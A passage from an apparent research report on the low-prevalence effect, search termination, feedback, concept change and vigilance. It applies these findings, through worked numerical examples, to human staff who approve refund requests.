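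A sluggish threshold can increase missed fraud, because approvers underreact to the cost of fraud as well as to its rarity. In the running example, rarity should raise the cut-off by 1.95 and the tenfold cost of a miss should lower it by 1.15. Suppose an approver makes three-quarters of the first adjustment and a third of the second, roughly as Zheng's participants did. The cut-off is then about 2.08 instead of 1.79, and the miss rate is 53% instead of 42%. This assumes that people behave the same way at odds of 49 to one as at three to one, which nobody has shown. The total cost is only about 4% above the minimum, because the approver also stops fewer honest customers.

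In the mammography study, the radiologists seem to have reacted too little to rarity. Judging by the formula and their error rates, their threshold in the clinic, where prevalence was about 1%, was the best one if a missed cancer is about 80 times as bad as a false alarm. In the laboratory, where half of the cases had cancer, their threshold was the best one if a miss was less than twice as bad. If they had applied the laboratory's ratio in the clinic, they would have missed about 99% of the cancers. These figures are rough, and errors had real consequences only in the clinic, but it is hard to read the clinic results as an overreaction to rarity.

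Weak evidence makes the shortfall larger. In *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism*, participants' thresholds were further from the ideal when image contrast was lower. The formula divides by d′, which helps to explain this. If 2% of requests are bad and the two kinds of error are equally serious, the best cut-off for an approver with a d′ of only 1 is about 4.4. That means approving almost everything, which few people would do if their job was to check requests.

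People may also misplace the threshold because they misjudge how common targets are, what each outcome is worth, or how similar targets are to other items, according to a model described in *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*. An approver could easily misjudge all three. Telling approvers the true rate of fraud may help less than a manager expects. According to *Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning*, people often make too little use of rates given in a written summary, but several studies have found that they do respond to rates they experience. Seeing a month of honest requests may therefore affect an approver's threshold more than reading a memo about fraud.

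### As bad requests become rarer

The ideal threshold keeps rising as prevalence falls, without leveling off. For an approver with a d′ of 2, when a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the ideal threshold produces a miss rate of 15% at 10% prevalence, 42% at 2% and 90% at 0.1%. If a new filter cuts prevalence from 10% to 2%, an ideal approver's miss rate therefore nearly triples, even though fewer bad requests get through.

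Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that people's actual thresholds also shifted with prevalence, while their sensitivity stayed the same. The shape of the relationship is less certain. Under the linear estimate from Caruso and colleagues, a fall in prevalence from 10% to 2% should shift the threshold only a fifth as much as a fall from 50% to 10%. Under the formula, which depends on the odds, it should shift the threshold about three-quarters as much.

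Fleck and Mitroff's results fit the formula better on this point. If sensitivity stayed constant in the group that could not correct its answers, the threshold rose by about 0.40 as prevalence fell from 50% to 10%, and by another 0.38 as it fell to 2%. The group had only ten people, but the meta-analysis provides little evidence about the second step because it compared every low-prevalence condition with one near 50%. The linear estimate probably understates how much the threshold rises when a filter makes bad requests even rarer.

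Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that a single threshold could not account for their results, because people also changed how long they searched before answering "no". In the model of two curves and one cut-off, the approver has already looked at everything relevant. If the approver never opens the photograph of the torn sheets, the watermark cannot make them more suspicious, and lowering the cut-off would catch that request only by stopping many honest ones that look the same.

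## Stopping early and looking for familiar signs

Wolfe and Van Wert model a search as a series of decisions about one item at a time. In their model, rarity raises the decision threshold for each item and lowers the quitting threshold, the amount of searching people do before concluding that nothing is there.

### Select, judge, then continue or quit

A screener looking for a knife in an X-ray of a suitcase first selects an object to look at, usually one that shares a feature with a knife, such as a long, thin shape. Godwin, Hout and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding potential pitfalls in visual search and eye-movement experiments*, describe the next step as deciding whether that object is the target. If it is, the search ends. If it isn't, the screener either selects another object or quits and clears the bag.

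The screener can therefore miss a knife by quitting before looking at it, or by looking at it and taking it for a pen.

The quick "no target" answers might instead come from the habit that Fleck and Mitroff blamed for hasty key presses. Wolfe and Van Wert tested this by putting a target in 98% of their simulated bags. If habit were responsible, people should have become faster at answering "present". Their "present" answers got no faster, but they took much longer to answer "no target" and raised more false alarms. People who expected a weapon in nearly every bag were evidently reluctant to stop looking for one.

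### How soon people stop

Researchers usually measure the quitting threshold by how long people take to answer "absent", because those searches end only when people decide to stop. In *The effects of local prevalence and explicit expectations on search termination times*, Ishibashi, Kita and Wolfe (2011) asked 15 novices to look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. In *Reduced low-prevalence visual search detriment with increasing age*, Goodhew and Edwards (2024) had 380 people look for a gun among ten everyday objects. They measured misses on the same 16 pictures at both prevalences, so the difference in misses cannot come from the pictures. In *Target-present guessing as a function of target prevalence and accumulated information*, Peltier and Becker (2017) tracked the eyes of 39 students looking for a T among 24 similar shapes.

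| Experiment | Prevalence | Average time to answer "absent" | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ishibashi and colleagues** | 6% | 1.2 seconds | 15% |
| | 50% | 1.5 seconds | 6% |
| | 94% | 2.7 seconds | 2% |
| **Goodhew and Edwards** | 4% | 1.8 seconds | 14% |
| | 50% | 2.3 seconds | 5% |
| **Peltier and Becker** | 10% | 5.4 seconds | 56% |
| | 50% | 7.0 seconds | 33% |
| | 90% | 8.7 seconds | 18% |

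Eye tracking confirmed that people answered faster because they searched less. Peltier and Becker's students looked at an average of 12.9 of the 24 shapes at 90% prevalence, 9.6 at 50% and 7.3 at 10%. At 10%, they typically stopped with more than two-thirds of the shapes unexamined.

Peltier and Becker also cut some searches short by removing the display after five fixations, or pauses of the eye, so the students had to answer without having seen most of the shapes. When there was no target, they guessed "present" 68% of the time at 90% prevalence, but only 6% of the time at 10%. This contradicts one detail of Wolfe and Van Wert's model, in which a person who stops without finding a target always answers "absent". It also suggests that people assume that what they have not examined matches what they expect. An approver who runs out of time halfway through a refund file would presumably assume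 that the other half is fine.

Stopping sooner may be sensible when targets are rare, just as a higher decision threshold may be. Suppose that opening one more tab in a refund file takes 20 seconds, which costs 10 cents at $18 an hour. The tab exposes one in five bad requests, and each one caught saves $80. If 2% of requests are bad, opening the tab saves an average of 32 cents per request. If 0.1% are bad, it saves less than 2 cents. With these invented figures, opening the tab is worthwhile only if more than about 0.6% of requests are bad.

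How long people search also depends on how much effort each answer takes. In *Effortful responses change quitting strategies in visual search*, participants searched for longer and missed fewer targets when "absent" took three key presses and "present" took one than when this was reversed. On most approval cards, approving, the equivalent of answering "absent", is the easier answer.

How quickly people find the targets that do appear also affects when they stop searching. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* reports experiments in which targets were secretly inserted into displays while people were searching. When the insertions let people find targets early, they inspected fewer items on displays without a target and gave up over 3 seconds (about 25%) sooner. If most of the bad requests that approvers catch have an obviously fake photograph,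 approvers may learn that a few seconds are enough. A filter that removes the obvious fakes would then push approvers to spend less time, because bad requests would be rarer, but also more time, because the remaining ones would take longer to find.

### What people go by

People need some estimate of prevalence to adjust to it. When Wolfe and Van Wert gradually raised and lowered prevalence over 1,000 displays, people's behaviour lagged behind the true rate. Wolfe and Van Wert estimated from this lag that people judge prevalence from roughly the last four dozen displays.

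Ishibashi and colleagues found no reliable effect of the last ten bags. But in a larger data set from a simpler letter search, they found that people took about a tenth of a second longer to answer "absent" when seven of the last ten displays had contained a target than when three had. Each display seems to have a small effect that accumulates.

If approvers keep a similar running estimate, it will be poor. At 2% prevalence, about 38% of runs of 48 requests contain no bad requests. If a fraud network sends ten similar claims within an hour, it may finish before the approver adjusts.

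Explicit warnings had less influence than experience. In a second experiment, Ishibashi and colleagues told people truthfully before each bag how likely it was to contain a target. This only modestly changed how long people took to answer "absent". Ishibashi and colleagues also describe experiments by Lau and Huang (2010), in which the background colour indicated whether the chance of a target was 10% or 50%. People searched for longer when the colour indicated a higher chance, but their miss rates followed the overall prevalence, even when the colours were always accurate. This is hard to explain if misses come entirely from stopping early, since the extra searching should have found some of the targets. A "high risk" label on refund requests might similarly make approvers spend longer on them without catching more bad ones.

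### Misses without a look and misses after one

Peltier and Becker (2016) used eye tracking to separate targets that people never looked at from those they looked at but did not recognise. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) reports that at 10% prevalence, people never looked at 76% of the targets they missed, and looked at the other 24% but rejected them. When targets were rare, people also spent less time on each harmless item and more on each target. Becker and colleagues interpret this to mean that people lean towards "not a target" before they examine an item, and need more time to overcome that leaning when the item is a target.

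*Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (Hout, Walenchok and colleagues, 2015) combined eye tracking with a task in which pictures appeared rapidly one after another. People could not end the task early but still missed rare targets more often than common ones, so early stopping cannot be the whole explanation.

Which kind of miss is more common depends on the task. In another eye-tracking experiment, people looked for two targets at once, one on 45% of displays and the other on 5%. Half of the displays contained a target throughout the experiment, so people had no reason to give up early. They missed the rarer target more often, mainly because they failed to recognise it when they looked at it.

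The 76% figure also comes from large displays of similar shapes, which people have to examine one by one. A refund card with three lines of text has little to overlook, so an approver's misses would more often come from seeing a problem without recognizing it. *Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022) gives the example of a typo that a reader looks at but doesn't notice. An approver could miss a mismatched delivery date in the same way. A file with six tabs can hold much more evidence that the approver never sees.

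### Searches that nobody can quit

Becker and colleagues reasoned that if three-quarters of misses come from stopping early, the prevalence effect should shrink sharply when people can't stop early. They asked 193 people to look for a T or an L among 24 shapes. Some saw 240 still displays for six seconds each. The others watched shapes drift across the screen for 24 minutes and pressed a key only when they saw a target, so they never gave an "absent" answer.

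The effect did not shrink noticeably. Across both versions, people found 48% of the targets at 40% prevalence and 44% at 10%, and the gap was about the same for moving shapes as for still ones. In a second experiment, 115 people each looked for two targets, one that appeared on 40% of displays and another that appeared on 10%. They found 41% of the common targets and 37% of the rare ones, again with no reliable difference between moving and still displays. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* (Chan and Chan, 2022) had also reported a prevalence effect, using shapes that stayed in place but changed colour.

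Becker and colleagues explain their results with an earlier theory by Chun and Wolfe. In that theory, a quick first impression of the whole scene gives every item a level of activation, which is higher for items that stand out or resemble the target. People then examine only the items whose activation exceeds a threshold. If rarity raises this threshold, fewer items seem worth examining. In a still display, people run out of candidates and answer "absent" sooner. In a moving display, targets drift past unexamined.

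The experiments are weaker evidence against early stopping than the paper's title suggests. Even in the still version, pressing the "absent" key did not bring up the next display, so people gained nothing by stopping early. The prevalence effect was only about 5 percentage points in both versions, so the experiment could not have detected a modest difference between them. In Peltier and Becker's 2017 search through similar shapes, an answer did end the search, and detection fell from 67% at 50% prevalence to 44% at 10%. This larger effect is consistent with people stopping early partly because it lets them move on, though the experiments also differed in other ways, including feedback. Becker and colleagues also did not track eye movements, so they could not rule out that people sometimes looked away from the moving shapes.

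The theories suggest different remedies for a refund queue. An approver who stops early to save time might read more if the company relaxed its hourly target, but one who sees nothing else worth opening would have no reason to use the extra time.

### Familiar signs and rare kinds of target

People judge which items are worth examining by what they have been finding. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people looked for two rare targets, a T and an O, while the researchers planted extra targets of each kind at different rates. Detection improved most for the letter the researchers planted more often. In a further experiment, eye tracking showed that people's attention went to shapes with features of the frequently planted target, but they inspected the same number of items and their decision threshold did not change.

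How strongly people favor a target in search depends on how often it appears. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes an experiment in which people searched for several targets that appeared at different rates. They were slower to find the rarer targets and missed more of them.

Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, examined much rarer targets than a laboratory can easily test. In data from millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a mobile baggage-screening game, players spotted only about a quarter of the rarest items. Across item types, the detection rate rose with the logarithm of frequency, which accounted for 92% of the variation (adjusted R²). Each tenfold fall in frequency therefore lowers detection by about the same number of percentage points. A fall from 1% to 0.1% lowers it about as much as a fall from 10% to 1%, even though it removes far fewer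 targets from the stream.

People playing a game in their free time are not professional screeners, and these players also had less chance to learn what the rarest items look like. They may have missed those items because the items were unfamiliar as well as because they didn't expect to see them. An approver would have the same difficulty with a new kind of fraud, so this casts more doubt on why the players missed the items than on the comparison with approvers.

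Mitroff and Biggs point out that a target category can be uncommon while some types within it are far rarer. About 0.5% of screening mammograms show cancer, but architectural distortion, one possible sign of cancer, appears in fewer than 0.05%. The same could be true of refund requests. If 2% are bad and nearly all of those involve fake damage, manipulated agents may account for one or two requests in a thousand.

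### A refund file, step by step

No one seems to have recorded how approvers read refund files, so applying these findings to them is inference, and the figures in the example are invented. Suppose a file opens on a summary with the amount, the customer's reason and the agent's recommendation, while the photograph, the delivery record and the customer's conversation with the agent are in separate tabs.

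After reading the summary, the approver chooses a tab. If nearly all recent fraud has involved fake damage, they probably open the photograph first and look for the usual signs, such as a watermark or a tear that does not look like torn cotton. They then decide whether the photograph is suspicious enough to refuse or escalate the request. If it isn't, they open another tab or approve the refund.

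Suppose that of the 20 bad requests in the daily queue of 1,000, 12 use fake photographs, 6 are false claims that a parcel never arrived and 2 are refunds that customers got by manipulating the agent. The evidence for each appears in only one tab, and the approver recognises it 80% of the time when that tab is open.

| Kind of bad request | Number a day | Tab with the evidence | How often the approver opens it | Missed |
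|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fake damage** | 12 | Photograph | Always | 2.4 (20%) |
| **False non-delivery** | 6 | Delivery record | Half the time | 3.6 (60%) |
| **Manipulated agent** | 2 | Conversation | One time in ten | 1.8 (92%) |

The approver misses about 8 of the 20 bad requests on average, or 39%, but manipulation almost always works. In about 5 of the 8 misses, the approver never opened the tab with the evidence. A lower decision threshold could therefore prevent at most the other 3, unless the approver also stopped requests because of unrelated details.

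The approvers' experience would also tend to preserve the pattern. If five approvers shared this queue, each would receive a manipulated request about once every two and a half days. They would nearly always approve it without opening the conversation, so they would have little reason to start opening conversations.

Refund files differ from search displays in ways that could help or hurt. Tabs have labels and fixed positions, so a company can require approvers to open them in a set order, which is impossible with the contents of a suitcase. But the evidence of fraud may lie in a combination of tabs. A photograph of a broken blue lamp is suspicious only to someone who has also seen that the customer ordered a green one. An approver could open both tabs, find nothing wrong with either and still miss the mismatch. Wolfe and Van Wert's model, in which the searcher judges each item separately,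 does not cover that kind of evidence.

### What click and dwell-time logs could show

A company can record which tabs an approver opens, in what order, and how long the approver spends before deciding. When a refund turns out to be fraudulent, the company can check whether the approver had opened the tab with the evidence. This would roughly reproduce Peltier and Becker's division between targets people never looked at and targets they failed to recognise. The company could also find that approvers hardly ever open the conversation, or that they open fewer tabs after a filter makes bad requests rarer.

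An opened tab does not prove that the approver read it, and a card that displays everything at once produces no clicks to record. Opening a tab that the approver skipped might not have prevented the miss either. The company can also classify only the misses it discovers, which are unlikely to be typical. If warehouse staff find false damage claims but nobody rereads old conversations, the analysis will omit manipulated requests.

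Dwell time is harder to interpret than clicks. Goodhew and Edwards distinguished people who kept searching for longer from people who took longer to process what they saw. They measured persistence by how long people took to answer "absent" at low prevalence, and processing speed by how long they took to find a gun at high prevalence. In their analysis of age differences, persistence was associated with a smaller prevalence effect and slow processing with a larger one. Ranking approvers by average time per request would mix persistence with slow processing. Comparing each approver's time on approvals with their time on correct refusals might help separate the two, although refusals also involve more typing.

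Long dwell times may not indicate attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, gave 60 people 1,420 letter searches each, at either 10% or 50% prevalence. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. People who said their minds had wandered had missed more targets, but had also taken longer to answer "absent". Dewis and colleagues attribute most of the prevalence effect to mind wandering. Their evidence is mixed, because several of their statistical models fitted almost equally well and they still found a direct effect of prevalence on misses in one analysis. The finding about time still makes an approval log harder to interpret, because a slow approval may mean either careful reading or a wandering mind, while a quick one may mean that the approver stopped early.

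## What approvers learn about their mistakes

An approver who grants a manipulated refund without opening the conversation usually hears nothing more about it. But in many laboratory experiments, volunteers find out after every answer whether they were right. This feedback seems to account for much of the low-prevalence effect. Without it, the effect is usually weaker, and in some tasks it reverses and people start to call harmless items bad.

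### Why hearing "correct" raises the threshold

Suppose an approver working through the queue of 1,000 requests, 20 of them bad, were told after each decision whether it was correct. An approver who approved everything would see the message "correct" 980 times a day. Each of those messages would reward an approval, and the approver would learn from them how rare bad requests are.

Lyu and colleagues attribute the higher threshold to people's errors, which are mostly false alarms when targets are rare. Without feedback, people see only their own answers. They notice that they keep saying "no target" and may suspect they are overlooking something, so they have a reason to say "target" more often.

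The meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues supports the first half of this account. Across 56 comparisons from 28 publications, the threshold rose 0.97 standard deviations more in experiments with trial-level feedback than in those without it (b = −0.97, 95% confidence interval −1.86 to −0.08). The average shift with feedback must be at least as large as the pooled shift of 1.80, so the average without feedback should be at least about 0.8, which is still a large effect.

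The estimate is imprecise, and the experiments differed in ways other than feedback. Caruso and colleagues ran 24 such analyses, and about one in twenty would reach significance by chance, though feedback was the influence they had set out to test. Experiments that compared feedback with no feedback in the same task provide better evidence.

A manager's weekly fraud report is closer to what researchers call block feedback, a summary after a batch of decisions. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect of such summaries (b = 0.14, interval −0.27 to 0.55), but all six estimates came from one publication, so the question is open. They suggest that feedback may need to be immediate because people pick up the shift as a habit without noticing. They cite research in which delayed feedback disrupted that kind of learning but not deliberate learning.

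### Research proposals and the opposite drift

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found the reverse of the low-prevalence effect. When clear cases became rare and people got no feedback, they counted more borderline items as targets.

One of their experiments looks a lot like an approval queue. The researchers wrote 381 short proposals for studies on human volunteers and paid 361 Americans to rate, from 1 to 7, whether the studies should go ahead. They used the average ratings to pick 113 ethical proposals, 80 ambiguous ones and 80 unethical ones. In one ethical proposal, participants would list cities they would like to visit. In an ambiguous one, they would be given a plant, told it was a remedy for itching, and observed to record their reaction when it made them itch. In an unethical one, they would be asked to lick frozen human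 faeces.

Eighty-four Harvard students played the part of an ethics board. Each read 240 proposals, one at a time and at their own pace, and pressed a key marked "approve" or "reject". They knew that the mix might change. For half of the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the others, the share stayed at a third for the first 96 proposals, then fell in steps to about 4%, or roughly three proposals, in the last 72.

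The researchers compared each group's first 48 decisions with its last 48. Students who saw a steady mix of proposals rejected ambiguous ones about as often at the end as at the start. When unethical proposals became rare, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones, so a study like the one with the itching plant had a better chance of approval early in the session than late.

In several ways, this task is closer to refund approval than an X-ray search is. The students read text, took their time, chose between approving and rejecting, and never learned whether they had been right. By the end, prevalence was near the 2% of the running example. But the proposals averaged only 25 words, so there was no second tab to skip. A refund decision can also depend on a fact, such as whether a parcel arrived, while no fact settles whether the itching study is ethical. The result concerns ambiguous proposals,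 so it doesn't show whether the students became better or worse at catching the clearly unethical ones.

Levari and colleagues think people judge each item against others they have seen recently. After a long run of harmless proposals, a mildly deceptive one stands out. Their other experiments suggest this drift is hard to resist. People who sorted coloured dots into "blue" and "not blue" began to call purple dots blue as blue ones became rare. They did so even when the researchers told them that blue dots would "definitely decrease", or instructed and paid them to stay consistent.

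The warning about blue dots is also relevant to Lyu and colleagues' later explanation. People who knew that blue dots were becoming rarer had no reason to worry about saying "not blue" more often, yet their judgments still drifted. Comparison with recent items is therefore probably part of the cause. But the warning gave no figure, so people could still have underestimated how rare blue dots would become.

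### The same task with and without feedback

Lyu and colleagues ran the dot experiment online, giving each person 600 dots with feedback and 600 without, and analysed the answers of 51 people. In each part, half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range, and then the share dropped to 10%. Once blue became rare, people called fewer dots blue with feedback and more without it. Their sensitivity hardly changed in either case. In a pilot version, the threshold for calling a dot blue rose about twice as much with feedback as it fell without it.

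A second experiment used shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded. Feedback again produced a low-prevalence effect, but the opposite drift appeared only among people who did the no-feedback part first. Those who began with feedback seem to have kept the higher threshold they had learned from it.

Other researchers have since varied feedback in tasks that are closer to real inspection work:

- Papesh, Heisick and Warner (2018), in *The persistent low-prevalence effect in unfamiliar face-matching*, had people judge whether two photographs showed the same person. Mismatches, such as a borrowed identity card would produce, were the rare targets.
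- Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, collected judgements of skin lesions from 803 users of an image-labelling app. Each set of 80 images contained either 20% or 50% cancers.
- Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to pick out abnormal white blood cells, whose share fell from 50% to 20%.
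- Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, a conference poster, compared 106 people who searched for a T among Ls with feedback and 98 who did so without it. The T appeared on either 80% or 20% of displays.

With feedback, all of these experiments found the usual low-prevalence effect. The table gives what happened without it.

| Task | Effect of lower prevalence without feedback |
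|---|---|
| **Coloured dots** (Lyu and colleagues) | Reversed: people called more dots blue |
| **Faces** (Papesh and colleagues) | Slightly reversed: fewer misses and more false alarms |
| **Letter search** (Cox) | No reliable change in misses, but more false alarms |
| **Skin lesions** (Wolfe) | No reliable change in the threshold |
| **Blood cells** (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe) | No reliable change in the threshold, for novices or professionals |

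The reversal is clearest for colours, where people decide for themselves what counts as blue. For cells and lesions, where an expert could give the right answer, removing feedback mostly cancelled the effect. Face matching falls in between, and its results conflict. According to the review by Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching* (Davis and colleagues) also found a reversal without feedback, while *You shall not pass* (Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues, 2020) found no significant change in the threshold. The pattern may depend on how clear the right answer is, but the review notes that nobody has tested this systematically.

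Feedback also affects how long people search. Cox's volunteers gave up sooner at low prevalence only when they got feedback. In Wolfe's data, people answered 76 milliseconds faster at low prevalence with feedback and 24 milliseconds faster without it. The 24-millisecond difference disappeared in one version of the analysis.

There is much less evidence that feedback improves skill. *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* reports two experiments with a total of 518 people, in which trial-level feedback reduced bias but left sensitivity unchanged. The professionals who judged blood cells were no better at telling abnormal cells from normal ones when they got feedback. Telling people only that they were wrong does not explain what they overlooked. An approver might well improve after learning a specific cue, such as that real cotton frays when it tears, but these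 experiments did not test that kind of lesson.

### When people already know that targets are rare

The low-prevalence effect can also occur without feedback. The radiologists in the mammography study missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, where they had no trial-level feedback. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe think such professionals already know how rare the disease is. They cite an earlier experiment on blood cells in which Trueblood and colleagues told people the prevalence before each block and gave no feedback. Both novices and experts showed the effect.

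Their own experiment is consistent with this. Professionals who began without feedback demanded more evidence from the outset than a neutral observer would, even though half of the cells were abnormal and nobody had told them what to expect. Novices who began without feedback started out neutral. The professionals may have brought their threshold from work, though the researchers did not know how common abnormal cells were there.

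People may also be able to work out prevalence for themselves. In *Counterfactual Reasoning Underlies the Learning of Priors in Decision Making*, Zylberberg, Wolpert and Shadlen (2018) argue that people learn base rates from their own decisions, without a teacher. Their participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving while the more common direction changed every 15 to 42 trials. If approvers can do this too, they would learn that fraud is rare even if no one checked their work.

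Once people have learned a threshold from feedback, they may keep it for some time. Wolfe's volunteers could take several sets of images over six days. After a set with feedback and few cancers, they needed more evidence to report a cancer in the next set. After a set with feedback and many cancers, they needed less. These effects showed no sign of fading over the second half of the next set, or when the sets were more than two hours apart. Sets without feedback had no clear after-effect. An approver might carry a threshold from training, or from one bad week of complaints, into months with very little feedback.

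### Complaints arrive first

Refund approvers usually get one-sided feedback. A wrongly refused customer may complain within hours, but a wrongly approved refund may be discovered weeks later or never.

Wolfe describes a similar imbalance at airports. When screeners stop a suspect bag, a colleague opens it on the spot and the screeners learn whether they were right, but they probably get no feedback when they miss a weapon.

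The imbalance makes false alarms look more common than they are. In the running example, if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off produces about 8 misses and 36 false alarms a day. Suppose, using invented rates, that half of the wrongly refused customers complain and one in ten of the bad refunds approved comes to light. The approver then hears about 18 false alarms a day and, on average, less than one miss. False alarms are about 80% of the approver's mistakes but 96% of the mistakes the approver hears about.

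In the earlier example, an approver who made misses and false alarms equally common settled at a cut-off of about 2.25, with 12 of each a day. If the approver could balance only the mistakes that were discovered, the cut-off would be about 2.7, which would wrongly stop only 3 honest customers a day but let through 15 of the 20 bad requests. This would happen even if the approver did not fear complaints and treated them only as information.

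The argument depends on how approvers interpret hearing nothing after about 950 approvals a day. If they take the silence as a sign that they were right, they are much like people who keep being told "correct". In a similar experiment by Han and Dobbins (2008), cited by Wolfe, people demanded more evidence when falsely told that their misses were correct, and less when falsely told that their false alarms were correct. But if approvers learn nothing from the silence, they are closer to Levari's students, and their threshold could stay the same or fall.

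Complaints are also poorer feedback than a message on the screen. An approver who handles 1,000 requests in an eight-hour day will have made about 250 more decisions by the time a complaint arrives two hours later. If Caruso and colleagues are right that feedback works mainly when it is immediate, this delay should weaken its effect. Dishonest customers can complain too, so a complaint does not prove that the refusal was wrong. Complaints also go to the shop, where the AI agent or another member of staff may settle them without telling the approver. If a company usually works this way, the approver gets hardly any feedback, however many customers complain.

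### Rival predictions for a refund queue

Suppose a company installs a filter that cuts the share of bad requests reaching approvers from 10% to 2%. The queue stays at 1,000 requests a day, and the remaining bad requests are as hard to spot as before. The approver has a d′ of 2 and, before the filter, uses the best cut-off for when a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The research suggests three possible outcomes.

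| | Cut-off | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Stops a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the filter** | 0.95 | 15% | 17% | 240 |
| **After: the threshold rises to its new best value** | 1.79 | 42% | 4% | 48 |
| **After: the threshold stays where it was** | 0.95 | 15% | 17% | 185 |
| **After: the approver keeps stopping 240 requests a day** | 0.75 | 11% | 23% | 240 |

A rise in the threshold is the low-prevalence effect, and here it is also the best response. An unchanged threshold matches what happened with blood cells when people got no feedback. The last row shows a simple form of concept change, in which the approver expects to refuse about a quarter of requests and keeps doing so when far fewer are bad. Each day, that approver misses only 2 bad requests but stops about 222 honest customers. Under the assumed costs, the total harm is twice what it would be at the best threshold. The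 low-prevalence effect would lose the company more money to fraud, but concept change could do more harm overall, and the company's fraud figures would not show it.

The low-prevalence effect seems more likely in experienced approvers. They know that most customers are honest, and they are more likely to hear from customers they wrongly refuse than to learn of the frauds they let through. Concept change is more plausible for new approvers who don't know what share of requests is bad, and for rules that leave a lot to judgement. Judging whether a crease in a dress is a sign of wear is rather like judging whether a dot is blue. The same approver could show both effects. After the filter removes the obvious fakes, the approver might refuse more dresses with a faint crease while still approving manipulated refunds without opening the conversation.

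The number of refusals alone can't distinguish the second row of the table from the third, because it falls in both. Complaints from honest customers are a better first clue, though they provide no information about misses. Assuming wrongly refused customers complain at a steady rate, complaints should fall sharply if the threshold rises and increase if approvers start to see fraud in ordinary requests.

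To distinguish the low-prevalence effect from concept change more clearly, the company could use a fixed set of borderline requests whose true status it knows, for instance because warehouse staff later inspected the item. It could put half of them in the queue before the filter goes live and a matched half some weeks afterwards. The low-prevalence effect would lead approvers to let through more of the bad requests and refuse fewer of the honest ones, while concept change would lead them to refuse more of both. Some approvers should keep the old mix of requests throughout, as half of the students in Levari's study did, because people's standards may also change with experience.

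To test whether complaints raise approvers' threshold for refusing a request, the company could show a random half of them every complaint about their refusals on the day it arrives, and show the others none. If the threshold rises only among approvers who see complaints, one-sided feedback is the cause. If it rises equally in both groups, knowing that bad requests are rare is probably enough to raise it.

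## Long shifts and falling alertness

An approver may also miss bad requests because the shift has gone on too long. Psychologists call the fall in detection over time on a monitoring task the vigilance decrement. It is easy to confuse with the low-prevalence effect because the classic experiments combined long watches with rare targets. But if 2% of requests are bad all day, rarity alone can't explain why an approver who has done the job for months catches fewer of them at four in the afternoon than at nine in the morning.

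### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British radar observers on long flights over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more German submarines as their watches went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published his first results in 1948. In his test, as described in Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, volunteers watched a 6-inch pointer move one step a second around a blank white surface and reported when it skipped a step. Shalev gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How one man beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. At either rate, at most about 1% of the movements were skips.

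*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on the work of tank crews, reports that the accuracy of volunteers who watched for two hours fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then declined more gradually. Volunteers who took a half-hour break after the first half-hour recovered completely.

In another version, volunteers watched the clock while waiting for a telephone call. After an hour, the caller urged them to try harder, and their detection rate rose sharply afterward. The interruption may have mattered more than the encouragement. Mackworth told other volunteers to be on high alert while an aircraft on a second display crossed a danger zone, but they did no better than usual.

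Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, combined 37 later studies of simple visual signals. When the signal was stationary, detection fell only slightly, and almost all of the drop occurred within about 35 minutes. The drop was larger for moving signals, which Teichner attributed partly to eye fatigue. He considered the data poor because few researchers had properly measured how well people detected the signals before the watch began. In some experiments, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline in detection, though they missed many signals throughout.

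### Training with too many bad examples

Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969), in *Signal Probability and Vigilance*, studied rarity and time on task in the same experiment. Volunteers saw a row of six discs every two seconds for 40 minutes and looked for rows in which one disc was slightly larger. These signals made up 2%, 6%, 18%, 24% or 36% of the rows, with a separate group for each rate. When signals were more common, people detected a larger share of them and raised more false alarms. Their decision threshold changed with the signal rate, but their sensitivity did not. This was essentially the low-prevalence effect that Wolfe and his colleagues found in visual search 36 years later.

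Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, that the threshold also rose during the 40 minutes, especially when signals were rare. The rise was small compared with the effect of rarity, and sensitivity again stayed the same.

In studies published in 1964 and 1967, Colquhoun and Baddeley found that expectations carry over from training. People who trained with frequent signals later detected more than people who trained with rare ones, whatever the rate in the test. This makes the classic experiments harder to interpret, because volunteers usually practised with far more signals than appeared during the watch. They may have started by expecting too many signals and become less willing to report one as they learned the true rate. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this account. People at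 first reported more signals than there were, and their reports then fell towards the true number.

The same could happen to a newly trained approver. Suppose a company trains approvers on sample requests of which 20% are bad. If d′ is 2 and a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the best cut-off for that mix is about 0.54. An approver who uses this cut-off on the running example's queue catches about 19 of the 20 bad requests each day but also stops about 288 honest customers. As the approver learns how rare fraud is and raises the cut-off to 1.79, the best value for this queue, the daily totals fall to 12 bad requests caught and about 36 honest customers stopped.

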